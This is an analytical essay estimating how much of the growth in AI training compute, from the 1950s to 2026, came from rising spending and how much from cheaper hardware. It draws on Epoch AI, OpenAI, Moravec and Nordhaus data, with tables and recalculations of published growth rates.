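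The cost of a frontier training run has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) reported the same rate in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, using an earlier version of the data with 45 models.

The result holds up well to changes in the assumptions. Selecting the top 3, 5 or 20 models instead of the top 10 gives similar growth. Doubling the depreciation rate to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year raises the average cost by 30% but does not significantly change its growth rate. Leaving out the TPU models has a larger effect, raising the growth rate to about 3.0 (interval 2.4 to 3.7), but only 22 models remain.

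The choice of models can matter even more. In an earlier study for Epoch AI, published in January 2023, Ben Cottier estimated that training costs for 124 systems grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or 3.1-fold. But for the 25 systems he classed as large-scale, which used unusually large amounts of compute for their time, costs grew by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.6-fold. The early part of that smaller sample included two extreme cases, the Go-playing programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which made growth across the sample look slower.

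Extending the slower trend gave a cost of $80 million for a large-scale system at the start of 2030. GPT-4 reached half that sum within two months of the study's publication. Cottier also made an adjusted forecast, which put the most expensive run in 2025 at $380 million, with an interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion. This was much closer to what followed. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost $500 million to train.

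Cottier's first study also shows why it is difficult to separate spending from price-performance. He calculated most costs by dividing training compute by the number of operations a dollar would buy according to the general trend in GPU prices, assuming 35% utilization and a two-year hardware life. The growth in spending was therefore just the growth in compute minus the growth in price-performance, so it offered no independent evidence of how much spending and price-performance each contributed to the growth in compute. The 2024 study comes closer to a separate measurement because it uses the prices of the chips that developers trained on, but the researchers still had to calculate some of the chip-hours from training compute.

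### Why newer estimates show faster growth

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, but Epoch AI's page of cost estimates for individual models still gives 2.4-fold. Over five years, the first rate would multiply costs by about 525 and the second by about 80. The dashboard gives no sample, period or uncertainty interval for its rate.

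The higher rate, 3.5-fold a year, probably describes language models since 2020. On the same dashboard, training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since then, which implies that compute per dollar grew 1.43-fold a year. That is plausible for hardware, since Epoch AI elsewhere uses 1.35-fold (interval 1.25 to 1.47) and its data on chip sales since 2023 give 1.49-fold. If costs had grown only 2.4-fold a year, each dollar would have had to buy 2.1 times as much compute every year, more than the roughly 1.9-fold gain that better chips and a switch to 8-bit arithmetic could supply together.

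Individual models support a rate between the two. From GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025, Epoch AI's estimates rise as follows:

| | GPT-3 | Grok 4 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.2-fold |
| Training spending | $2 million | $500 million | 2.9-fold |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 1.44-fold |

FLOP per dollar grew at almost exactly the rate the dashboard implies. But spending on these two models grew less than 3.5-fold a year because their compute grew less than 5-fold a year. Two models are too few to establish the rate, especially when their costs are rounded to one digit.

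Differences in the data could explain why the newer rate is higher. The 2.4-fold trend covers 2016 to 2023 and includes image models and game-playing programs. It also includes models trained on Google's low-cost TPUs. Without those models, the rate was already 3.0-fold.

Longer training runs are another likely cause. Cottier and colleagues cite 1.2-fold annual growth in training time, while Epoch AI finds 1.4-fold for frontier language models since 2020. If cluster costs kept growing at the same pace, the faster growth in training time alone would raise growth in training costs from 2.4-fold to 2.8-fold a year. One can't simply add this effect to that of the TPUs, because the two come from different samples.

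The rate for recent language models is therefore probably closer to 3 or 3.5 than to 2.4. The 2.4-fold rate is still the best documented and the right one for frontier models of all kinds between 2016 and 2023. If Epoch AI calculated the 3.5-fold rate by dividing compute by price-performance, that rate has the same weakness as Cottier's first study and can't be used to independently confirm how much of the growth came from spending.

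The two rates also give different dates for the first billion-dollar training run. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, costs would pass $1 billion around the start of 2027 if they grew 2.4-fold a year, and in late 2025 if they grew 3.5-fold a year. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but another company could have done a more expensive one without its cost becoming known.

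### What AI companies spend on compute

AI companies' compute budgets are now far larger than the estimated cost of any known training run. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about 4-fold a year and OpenAI's about 3-fold.

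OpenAI's $50 billion compute bill is 100 times the estimated cost of training Grok 4. At the same cost per operation, that money would buy 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times the compute of the largest known training run. But most of it has other uses, because a company's compute bill also covers answering users' requests, running experiments, and training every other model it builds, including those it never releases. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or inference.

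A hypothetical company spends $1 billion on compute in one year: $200 million on its largest training run, $500 million on experiments and $300 million on serving users. The next year it expands its research and gains many customers, so it spends $1.3 billion on experiments and $1.5 billion on serving users. If its largest run still costs $200 million, its total compute spending has tripled to $3 billion, but the training spending that enters the identity hasn't grown.

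Something similar may have happened at OpenAI in 2025. Epoch AI, which is independent of OpenAI, considers it likely that GPT-5, released in August, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released in February. Neither model appears in Epoch AI's cost table. If this is correct, OpenAI's most prominent new model required a smaller training run than its predecessor while the company's total spending on compute kept rising.

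A newer model can perform better with less training compute if its developers have found better methods. One is reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and learns from rewards for good answers. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, credits it with breakthrough results on several benchmarks. Reinforcement learning still uses training compute, but a developer can apply it to a smaller model and need less compute in total. Finding out which methods work takes many experiments, which add to the company's spending but not to the compute of the final run.

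Growth of 3-fold or 4-fold a year in company spending is poor evidence for the 3.5-fold growth in training costs, because total spending could grow faster or slower than the cost of a training run. For example, a company can assign more of its existing chips to one large run without raising its total spending.

Industry capital expenditure is an even less direct measure of what a run costs. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in AI that year. Some of that pays for maintaining existing systems, or for data-center leases and power contracts for later years. Epoch AI says AI capital expenditure is approaching $1 trillion a year and estimates that the leading AI developers probably don't use most AI compute.

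Capital expenditure also counts equipment at its full price. A typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and equip, by Epoch AI's estimate, and can then serve many models. *AI in 2030* estimates that the largest training runs used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power while they were under way. It also calculates that, if current trends continued, the cluster for a leading model in 2030 would cost about $200 billion, but developing the model would use up only billions of dollars of that value.

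### What developers have disclosed since early 2025

Most of the detailed cost estimates describe models released before 2025. Epoch AI's cost table has seven models from 2023, seven from 2024 and only one, Grok 4, from 2025 or later. The latest OpenAI model in it is GPT-4, from March 2023, and the latest Google model is Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024. The table has no Anthropic models, though the company's spending on compute has reached tens of billions of dollars a year.

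Outsiders now know more about companies' total computing power than about how much went into any single model. OpenAI, for example, has disclosed the total power capacity of its data centers, and Epoch AI calculates from this that the company has computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100 chips. But outsiders can't tell from that total how many chips were used in one training run, or for how long. For Google DeepMind, even the total is uncertain, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among the laboratory, cloud customers and other products. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents.

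Financial information has similar gaps. Epoch AI divides some AI companies' spending into research compute, other compute, staff and other costs, but for Anthropic it relies on projections reported in the press and cannot separate out staff costs. Spending on research compute covers experiments as well as final training runs, so it gives only an upper limit on what a company spent on its largest model.

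Estimates of growth in training spending since early 2025 therefore depend heavily on Grok 4 and on extending earlier trends. If developers have kept larger runs secret, spending has grown faster than estimates based on known models indicate. If more developers have taken the approach that Epoch AI attributes to GPT-5, growth in the largest runs may have slowed while company spending kept rising.

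## Growth from the 1950s to 2010

For the decades before 2009, the only way to estimate growth in spending per run is to subtract growth in price-performance from growth in compute, both in orders of magnitude. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the compute data, which are sparse for early systems.

### The record of training compute

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems from 1952 to 2022 that they considered milestones. Each had to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one criterion for importance, such as more than 1,000 citations, historical influence or use in a notable setting. Systems from 2020 onward were too new to judge by these criteria, so theyselected those at their own discretion.

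Sevilla and colleagues estimated compute with OpenAI's two methods, but papers often left out the details these required. According to their summary of the study, they often assumed that a GPU ran at 10% of its peak speed, and often guessed which GPU had been used from the year of publication. Before fitting a trend, they removed five systems that had used far less compute than others of their time, but kept those that had used far more, because they wanted to study the frontier.

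"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" divides the record into three eras. Training compute doubled roughly every 20 months until about 2010, and about every six months after that. In late 2015, large companies began training models with compute well above the existing trend, which the paper tentatively treats as a third era. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending.

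The growth rate of training compute changed around 2010, but compute did not jump suddenly. Many accounts date deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) from AlexNet in 2012. Sevilla and colleagues preferred 2010 because by then researchers commonly trained large models on GPUs and had built networks as deep as AlexNet. Using 2012 instead barely changes their results.

The trend line through the 19 systems from before 2010 has a doubling time of 21.3 months (95% interval 17.0 to 29.3) and ends at 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Adding the seven systems from 2010 and 2011 shortens the doubling time to 19.6 months, and using only the ten that set a new record for compute gives 19.9 months. The paper's conclusion also gives a doubling time of 18 months, which matches none of these fits and probably comes from the rounded growth rate.

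OpenAI had found a similar trend in an addendum to *AI and Compute*, which extended its data back to 1959. Training compute doubled about every two years from then until 2012. OpenAI remarked that the field's booms and "AI winters", when enthusiasm and funding rose and collapsed, had little effect on the compute used. But the addendum added only ten papers, according to Sevilla and colleagues. That is about one every five years, so a winter of a few years could easily have gone unnoticed.

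For these older systems, OpenAI aimed only to get the order of magnitude right, because computer designs varied and many papers included few details about the machine. Sevilla and colleagues allowed for much less error when they calculated their interval. They resampled the data 1,000 times and multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2. If early estimates are often wrong by a factor of ten, the true interval is wider than 17 to 29 months.

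The choice of systems probably matters even more. In Epoch AI's current table, a perceptron (a simple early neural network) from March 1960 took 7.2 × 10⁸ FLOP to train, while ADALINE, another simple network, took 6.6 × 10³ three months later. That difference, a factor of about 100,000, is half of the growth over the whole period in orders of magnitude. Sevilla and colleagues also warn that their sample favors academic, English-language and well-known work. Because obscure papers from the 1960s are harder to find, they expect a larger sample to include more small recent systems and slightly lengthen the doubling time.

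### What remains for spending

At one doubling every 21.3 months, training compute doubled 32.7 times in the 696 months from 1952 to 2010, growing by 9.8 orders of magnitude.

For price-performance, Nordhaus's rates compound to 11.1 orders of magnitude between 1952 and 2006. Coyle and Hampton's rate for CPUs adds about 0.4 by 2010, for a total of 11.4. Subtracting this from 9.8 leaves −1.6, so spending per run would have fallen about 40-fold in constant dollars. The other price series give quite different answers:

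| Price trend | Growth in price-performance, 1952–2010 (orders of magnitude) | Left for spending |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, extended with Coyle and Hampton | 11.4 | −1.6 |
| The three series in AI Impacts' comparison that count simple operations | 10.4 to 11.6 | −0.6 to −1.8 |
| Moore's law, if prices had followed it | 8.7 | +1.1 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, floating-point operations | 7.5 (6.3 to 8.9) | +2.3 (+0.9 to +3.5) |

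Spending per training run would have stayed constant if the amount of computation a dollar buys had grown tenfold every 5.9 years. The series that count simple operations show faster growth than that, which implies that spending per run fell. The floating-point series shows slower growth, which implies that spending per run rose nearly 200-fold.

Sevilla and colleagues describe the early trend as roughly matching Moore's law, but that doesn't show how much of the growth came from cheaper hardware, because the price of computation doesn't have to follow transistor counts. A tenfold error in the compute estimates at one end of the period would also change the growth attributed to spending by a factor of ten, and in most rows of the table that growth is itself about tenfold.

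### Thirty years at one MIPS

Evidence about the computers AI researchers used can help decide between these results. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) argued that AI research "marked time" for thirty years. He wrote that computers in general became about 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to an AI program stayed near 1 MIPS (one million instructions per second). Laboratories used the fall in prices to buy cheaper computers and more of them.

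In the 1950s the few AI centers had some of the largest computers in existence, such as the IBM 704. Moravec compares its cost to that of a 1998 supercomputer, at tens of millions of dollars. In the 1960s the centers used medium-sized machines costing a few million dollars, and for most of the 1970s they used the PDP-10, which ran at just under 1 MIPS. In the early 1980s many groups bought VAX computers, which delivered 1 MIPS for $100,000. By the mid-1980s a Sun-3 workstation offered about the same speed for $10,000, and by 1990 a basic personal computer offered it for $1,000.

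These prices fell from a few million dollars for somewhat less than 1 MIPS to $1,000 for 1 MIPS, so computing power per dollar improved several thousandfold, or perhaps 25,000-fold after inflation. Nordhaus's rates give about 110,000-fold for the same years. The machines that AI laboratories bought may therefore have improved somewhat less per dollar than computers in general, in which case spending fell less than Nordhaus's series suggests.

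Moravec's claim is about computers, not training runs, and he wrote partly from memory, having worked in the field since the early 1970s. Data on training compute provide a separate check and are consistent with his claim until 1986. No system in Epoch AI's table between 1960 and 1986 used more training compute than the perceptron's 7.2 × 10⁸ FLOP. The 1986 neural network that popularized backpropagation, a method for calculating how much each weight in a layered network contributed to the error, used 6.7 × 10⁸ FLOP.

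Steady doubling every 21.3 months would have multiplied training compute by about 120,000 between 1960 and 1990. If computers had not become faster, that growth would have lengthened a one-minute training run to 83 days. Almost all the actual growth came at the end of this period. Between 1986 and 1989, the largest run grew more than 2,000-fold, to 1.5 × 10¹² FLOP for a network that read handwritten postal codes.

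This late jump doesn't fit a complete freeze. If researchers were still using computers of about 1 MIPS, the additional compute must have come mostly from longer runs. They had good reason to try longer runs, since backpropagation gave them a practical way to train larger networks. Workstations probably helped too, because their owners could leave them running for weeks. Moravec recalls that researchers enjoyed having their own computers after years of waiting for time on shared ones.

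A single trend that doubles every 20 months averages over periods with very different growth. Epoch AI's table gives compute figures for 14 systems from 1957 to 1986, and a trend line through them doubles only about every five years. A line through the 47 systems from 1987 to 2009 doubles every 15 months, and it starts about 15 times higher than the earlier line ends.

Based on Nordhaus's prices, computation per dollar doubled about every two years between 1957 and 1986, while training compute doubled every five, so spending per run fell several hundredfold. From 1987 to 2009, computation per dollar doubled about every 14 months, slightly faster than compute, and spending per run fell perhaps two- or threefold. The 15-fold jump between the two lines offsets part of the earlier fall.

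The conclusion that spending fell before 1986 also holds if prices fell at Sandberg and Bostrom's rate, which is much slower than Nordhaus's. At that rate, computation per dollar grew by 3.8 orders of magnitude over those 29 years, while training compute grew by 1.7. Sandberg and Bostrom's series implies that spending rose substantially after 1987, but this assumes that prices fell at a constant rate throughout, and Nordhaus found that they fell much faster after 1985.

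The timing also agrees with Moravec's account. He found that the cost of the computers used in AI reached its lowest point in 1990. The computing power available to individual programs then doubled about every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. Once researchers stopped moving to cheaper machines, improvements in price-performance gave them more compute.

### What four training runs would have cost

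Few early systems have complete records of the computer, its price and the training time, but the computer used for the first perceptron is on record. According to *Mark I Perceptron*, an online history, the first version was a simulation on an IBM 704. It learned in about 50 trials to tell punch cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The US Office of Naval Research showed the simulation to the press in July 1958.

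A rough calculation of the rest uses Epoch AI's compute figures and Moravec's computer speeds, and assumes one floating-point operation per instruction. Older machines often needed several instructions per operation, so the calculated times are closer to minimums. The cost of a run is its share of the computer's price, spread over two years of continuous use, the lifetime Epoch AI assumes for modern chips.

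| System | Training compute | Computer | Price | Time | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, 1960 | 7.2 × 10⁸ FLOP | IBM 704, 0.1 to 1 MIPS | about $20 million | 12 minutes to 2 hours | $230 to $2,300 |
| NetTalk, 1987 | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP | VAX, 1 MIPS | $100,000 | 8 hours | $44 |
| Postal-code network, 1989 | 1.5 × 10¹² FLOP | Sun-3, 1 MIPS | $10,000 | 17 days | $240 |
| LSTM, 1997 | 3.2 × 10¹³ FLOP | 250-MIPS computer | about $1,800 | 36 hours | $4 |

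NetTalk learned to pronounce English text, and LSTM is a network design for sequences. The computers in the last three rows were typical of their time, but researchers may have used others. The 1997 speed is based on Moravec's yearly doubling since 1990. The 1997 price starts from his figure of $1,000 per MIPS in 1990 and falls at Nordhaus's rates. The IBM 704's price is in 1998 dollars, and the other prices are in the dollars of their time. Adjusting those prices for inflation would raise the later costs by less than half.

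The perceptron trained for only minutes or hours, but on one of the world's most expensive computers. The postal-code network needed about 2,000 times as much compute and probably cost no more, because compute on its machine was 2,000 times cheaper. By 1997 an even larger training run cost a few dollars. These figures suggest that spending stayed constant or fell, rather than rising 200-fold as Sandberg and Bostrom's series implies. But they aren't fully independent of Nordhaus's series, which draws partly on the same price data, collected by Moravec.

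### Why spending did not grow

Funding explains much of the move to cheaper computers. Moravec describes US support for AI after 1960 as a precaution. The first reasoning and translation programs had disappointed, but the Soviet satellite Sputnik had made the government fear another technological surprise, so it paid for medium-sized computers instead of the largest ones. Military funding fell sharply as the Vietnam War ended, and laboratories had to rely on small grants and aging equipment. In the late 1970s, Stanford's AI laboratory received a faster computer as a gift from the manufacturer. Funding recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, but many more research groups shared it.

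Leading researchers also doubted that they needed more computing power. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls concluding in the early 1970s that the PDP-10 was far too slow even for simple real-time computer vision. But his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were sufficient for human-level AI and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Researchers who shared his view had little reason to spend grants on larger computers.

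Spending more on training was also unattractive because learning often worked worse than hand-written rules on small computers. According to Moravec, hand-crafted programs gave the best results at 1 MIPS, and learning became better at around 100 MIPS, when programs had too many settings to adjust by hand. The first good programs for reading printed text, which appeared in the late 1980s on computers of about 10 MIPS, used hand-built detectors for parts of letters and very little learning. Programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples came once computers passed 100 MIPS.

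Even a researcher with money and a reason to spend it would have had trouble using many computers for one training run. In ordinary neural network training, each update to the weights depends on the previous one, so a second computer helps only if the work within an update can be split and the results exchanged quickly. With a single computer, the cost of a run is limited by the price of the machine and how long the researcher will wait. Three weeks on a $10,000 workstation uses up less than $300 of its value. OpenAI likewise suggested that the two-year doubling reflected limits on both how much compute a run could use and how much people were willing to spend.

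Epoch AI's table gives the number of processors for only six systems before 2010. Four used a single processor, and the other two, both language models from 2007, used 400 and 1,500. Training these two models mainly involved counting how often short sequences of words occur, which is easy to divide among computers. The larger took 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 7,000 times the value that Sevilla and colleagues' trend reaches in 2010. An organization with enough computers and a suitable method could therefore carry out training runs far above the trend before 2010.

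### Deep Blue

Computer chess attracted money that most AI research did not. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined a 32-processor computer with 256 chips designed for chess and examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue at about 3 million MIPS when playing chess, compared with 500 MIPS for a typical AI program a year later. He attributes the difference to prestige, since a winning chess computer brought its sponsor millions of dollars' worth of free advertising.

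But IBM spent this money on playing chess and very little of it on training. Deep Blue searched through possible moves, using stored openings and endgames and a scoring system that its developers had tuned with grandmasters' help. Epoch AI lists it as a notable system but gives no figure for its training compute. About ten seconds of its play took as many operations as training the 1997 LSTM network, if one instruction counts as one floating-point operation. IBM could clearly have paid for a training run far above the trend, but searching for moves was a better use of the hardware.

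Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program is a better example of an expensive early system that learned. It ran on an IBM 704, adjusted the weights in its scoring system and beat a strong human player. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 4.3 × 10⁸ FLOP. No system in Epoch's table clearly exceeded that figure between the perceptron of 1960 and the backpropagation network of 1986.

### The total for the period

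The total growth in training compute depends on where the record starts, because compute rose about a thousandfold between the first perceptron simulation and the 1960 simulation. Sevilla and colleagues' trend begins in 1952 and includes that rise, while OpenAI's begins in 1959 and misses most of it. The table divides each total between cheaper hardware and rising investment, using the slowest and fastest central estimates of growth in price-performance.

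| Period and compute trend | Growth in training compute (orders of magnitude) | Cheaper hardware | Spending per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010, Sevilla and colleagues | 9.8 | 7.5 to 11.6 | +2.3 to −1.8 |
| 1959–2012, OpenAI | 8.0 | 6.9 to 10.6 | +1.1 to −2.6 |

For the longer period, the log share of cheaper hardware is between 77% and 118%. A share above 100% means that hardware became cheaper faster than compute grew, so spending per run fell. This range does not include the uncertainty about compute growth, which could total 7.2 to 12.3 orders of magnitude based on the 95% interval for Sevilla and colleagues' doubling time.

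The floating-point price series supports the lower end of the range for hardware because it uses the right unit. The prices of the computers that laboratories bought support the upper end, as does the lack of growth in the largest training runs between 1960 and 1986. Spending per run in 2010 was most likely no higher than around 1960, and cheaper hardware probably accounts for nearly all of the growth in training compute before 2010.

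## Growth since 2010, and the two periods added together

Since about 2010, training compute has grown four- or fivefold a year while price-performance has grown less than 1.5-fold, so most of the growth has come from spending. Estimates of cheaper hardware's log share of the growth range from 8% to 44%, though most are close to a fifth or a quarter. They differ because they cover different years and use different prices, and because some measure training runs while others measure whole clusters or all the AI chips sold.

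### OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* found that training compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017. That is a doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI chose systems that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information for an estimate. It also checked most of the estimates with the systems' developers.

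OpenAI credited part of the growth to chips that perform more operations per second for a given price, but thought it was "primarily propelled" by researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. It didn't calculate how much each factor contributed, but two of its worked examples contain enough detail to do so. One is a 2016 Google project called Neural Architecture Search, which trained 12,800 small networks to find a good network design.

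| | AlexNet, 2012 | Neural Architecture Search, 2016 | Growth | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 2 | 800 | 400-fold | 70% |
| Days of training | 5.5 | 28 | 5.1-fold | 19% |
| Peak speed per GPU | 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s | 4.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s | 2.7-fold | 11% |
| Training compute | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP | 5,400-fold | 100% |

OpenAI assumed 33% utilization for both, so utilization has no effect on the result. Even if the newer GPU had cost no more than the older one, cheaper hardware would account for only 11% of the growth.

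This is an extreme case, because thousands of separate networks are easy to divide among chips. In OpenAI's description of typical large runs, chip speed accounts for more of the growth. From 2012 to 2014, most results used 1 to 8 GPUs rated at 1 to 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and from 2014 to 2016, large-scale results used 10 to 100 GPUs rated at 5 to 10 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Based on the geometric midpoint of each range, the number of GPUs grew 11-fold and their speed 5-fold, while compute grew 100-fold. Chip speed then accounts for 35% of the growth, the number of chips for 52%, and longer runs or better utilization for the rest.

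### Carey's reply

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) calculated what OpenAI's trend meant for costs. He used a doubling time of 3.5 months, at which compute grows tenfold every 0.97 years. He took two price trends from AI Impacts. In the long-run trend, computation per dollar grew tenfold every 4 years, and in the recent one, every 12 years. The log share of cheaper hardware is therefore 24% (0.97 / 4) with the long-run trend and 8% (0.97 / 12) with the recent one.

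Carey did not report these shares. He reported that the cost of the largest experiments was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. That is slightly too slow, because his formula treats 0.97, the number of years per tenfold increase, as the number of tenfold increases per year. The correct calculation subtracts one rate from the other:

1 / 0.97 − 1 / 12 = 0.95 orders of magnitude a year, or tenfold every 1.05 years

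1 / 0.97 − 1 / 4 = 0.78 orders of magnitude a year, or tenfold every 1.28 years

The error is small only because 0.97 happens to be close to 1.

The estimate for AlphaGo Zero is a more serious problem for both OpenAI and Carey. Carey puts it at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI now lists 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 250 times less. Epoch AI's figure may exclude the simulated games that produced the training data, and those games used most of the program's compute.

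With the lower figure, compute grew only 1,400-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero and doubled every 5.8 months. On Carey's price trends, cheaper hardware would then account for 13% to 40% of the growth. But Google's translation system GNMT, from September 2016, took 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP according to Epoch AI's table, 14,000 times as much as AlexNet four years earlier. That is 11-fold growth a year, so even without AlphaGo Zero, the largest training runs probably grew about as fast as OpenAI found, at least until 2016.

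### A doubling time of about six months

Later studies with more data found slower growth. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, and Epoch AI confirmed this in 2024 with three times as many compute estimates. It found that training compute for all notable models grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024 (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6), doubling every 5.9 months.

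Epoch AI defines frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute at release. Their compute grew faster, at 5.3-fold a year (4.9 to 5.7). This growth also slowed, from 6.9-fold a year in the data up to June 2020 to 4.2-fold (3.6 to 4.9) after 2018. The periods overlap, but the contrast suggests that the high rate OpenAI reported comes partly from an unusually fast period and partly from its choice of systems.

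One possible reason for the slowdown, which Epoch AI offers without much confidence, is that experiments before 2018 were small compared with the computing power developers could already obtain. On this account, experiments could expand quickly until they passed about 10²² FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters.

Epoch AI excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as outliers. Including them lowers the growth rate after 2018 from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year (2.8 to 4.1). Including them also made growth look slower in Cottier's first cost study.

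A more recent Epoch AI page on notable models is also slightly inconsistent. Its headline growth rate is 4.4-fold a year, but its regression on 428 models gives 4.7-fold (4.3 to 5.2). Over 15 years, the difference would compound to a factor of 2.7.

Because compute grew more slowly, cheaper hardware accounts for a larger share of the growth, even though hardware improved no faster. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years across all GPUs and every 2.07 years among GPUs used in machine learning. At these rates, cheaper hardware accounts for 20% to 24% of the growth in compute for notable AI models and 17% to 20% for frontier models.

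### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Training compute can also be divided into physical factors, which avoids the need for prices at first. Epoch AI did this for 63 frontier models published since 2018, leaving out models that were fine-tuned versions of others. It fitted a separate exponential trend to each factor:

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
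| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50 to 1.91 | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53-fold | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |

The three rates multiply to 3.65-fold growth a year, less than the 4.17-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly for training compute. The figures differ because some models have a known number of chips but no known training time, or the reverse, so each trend comes from a somewhat different set of models. For models with all three values, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, and the difference between this rate and the direct measurement is not statistically significant.

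The shares changed little when Epoch AI selected the top 5 or 15 models instead of the top 10. The largest difference was for the top 5, where the number of chips accounted for 48% of the growth.

The first two factors are clearly spending. A developer who uses 1.69 times as many chips for 1.53 times as long pays for 2.59 times as many chip-hours. The third, chip speed, is only partly a gain from cheaper hardware, because newer chips cost more. Higher chip prices correspond to roughly 30% of the growth in chip speed, both in Del Sozzo and colleagues' trends and in the comparison of the P100 with the GB300. Counting that part as spending reduces cheaper hardware's share of the growth in training compute from 27% to about 19%. On this count, spending grew 2.9-fold a year and FLOP per dollar grew 1.27-fold.

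This estimate includes some of the gain from shorter number formats. Epoch AI used each chip's speed in the format that the developer trained with. Where it didn't know the format, it assumed 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores if the chip had them. A switch from 32-bit to 16-bit training therefore counts as an increase in chip speed. This probably explains why chip speed grew 1.6-fold a year when Epoch AI started the trend in 2017, before many developers had switched. If chip speed grew at that rate and the other two rates were unchanged, cheaper hardware would account for 23% of the growth.

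### The cost of leading clusters

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives the cost and speed of each machine. The trends come from 57 systems that were among the ten fastest in the world when they began operating, between 2019 and March 2025. Their 16-bit performance grew 2.5-fold a year (90% interval 2.4 to 2.7) and their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year (1.8 to 2.1) in constant dollars, so performance per dollar grew 1.32-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for 30% of the growth in performance and increased spending for 70%, which supports the researchers' description of the growth as "primarily driven by a surge in AI investment".

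The same study divides the growth in performance about equally between the number of chips and the speed of each chip, both of which rose 1.6-fold a year. If all of the growth in chip speed were counted as cheaper hardware, cheaper hardware's share would be about half instead of 30%. The share is lower because the cost per chip, including its share of the server and network, grew 1.19-fold a year. That increase corresponds to 37% of the growth in chip speed, compared with 30% when only the cost of the chip itself is counted.

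Cluster performance is measured per second, so the 30% share leaves out the growth in training time. The performance of company-owned clusters, each counted in its fastest number format, grew 3.0-fold a year. Training runs also lengthened 1.4-fold a year, so training compute could grow 4.2-fold a year, in line with the rate Epoch AI found for the largest models. If training compute grew 4.2-fold a year while performance per dollar grew 1.32-fold, cheaper hardware's share of the growth was 19%. The physical breakdown of training runs gave the same figure, although the two calculations use different data on chips and prices.

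The cluster data cover only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and about half the systems used for the 25 largest training runs. The researchers expect 90% of the cost figures to be within a factor of three of the true cost, so the figures are better suited to trends than to single machines.

### The split with the latest figures

On Epoch AI's dashboard from November 2026, training compute for frontier language models is growing 5-fold a year, training costs 3.5-fold and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold. Cheaper hardware accounts for 25% of the growth in compute if its share is calculated from performance per dollar, and 22% if it is calculated as what remains after rising costs.

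These two shares may not be independent, since Epoch AI may have derived the cost trend from the trends in compute and price-performance. Those two trends also start in different years, compute in 2020 and price-performance in 2023. The 90% interval for price-performance gives a hardware share between 19% and 31%, but this range doesn't account for any error in the growth of compute.

The result is similar for OpenAI's total computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the company had the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which is about 4-fold growth a year. OpenAI's spending on compute has grown about 3-fold a year, leaving a factor of 1.33 a year, which corresponds to a hardware share of 21%. This figure is rough because it compares the company's capacity at the end of each year with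 its spending during the year.

### All the AI chips sold

Cheaper hardware accounts for a much larger share of growth across the whole industry. The combined computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If performance per dollar grew 1.49-fold a year, it accounts for 44% of that growth. Spending on chips would then have grown 1.68-fold a year, in line with the roughly 70% annual growth in capital expenditure that Epoch AI reports for the largest cloud companies.

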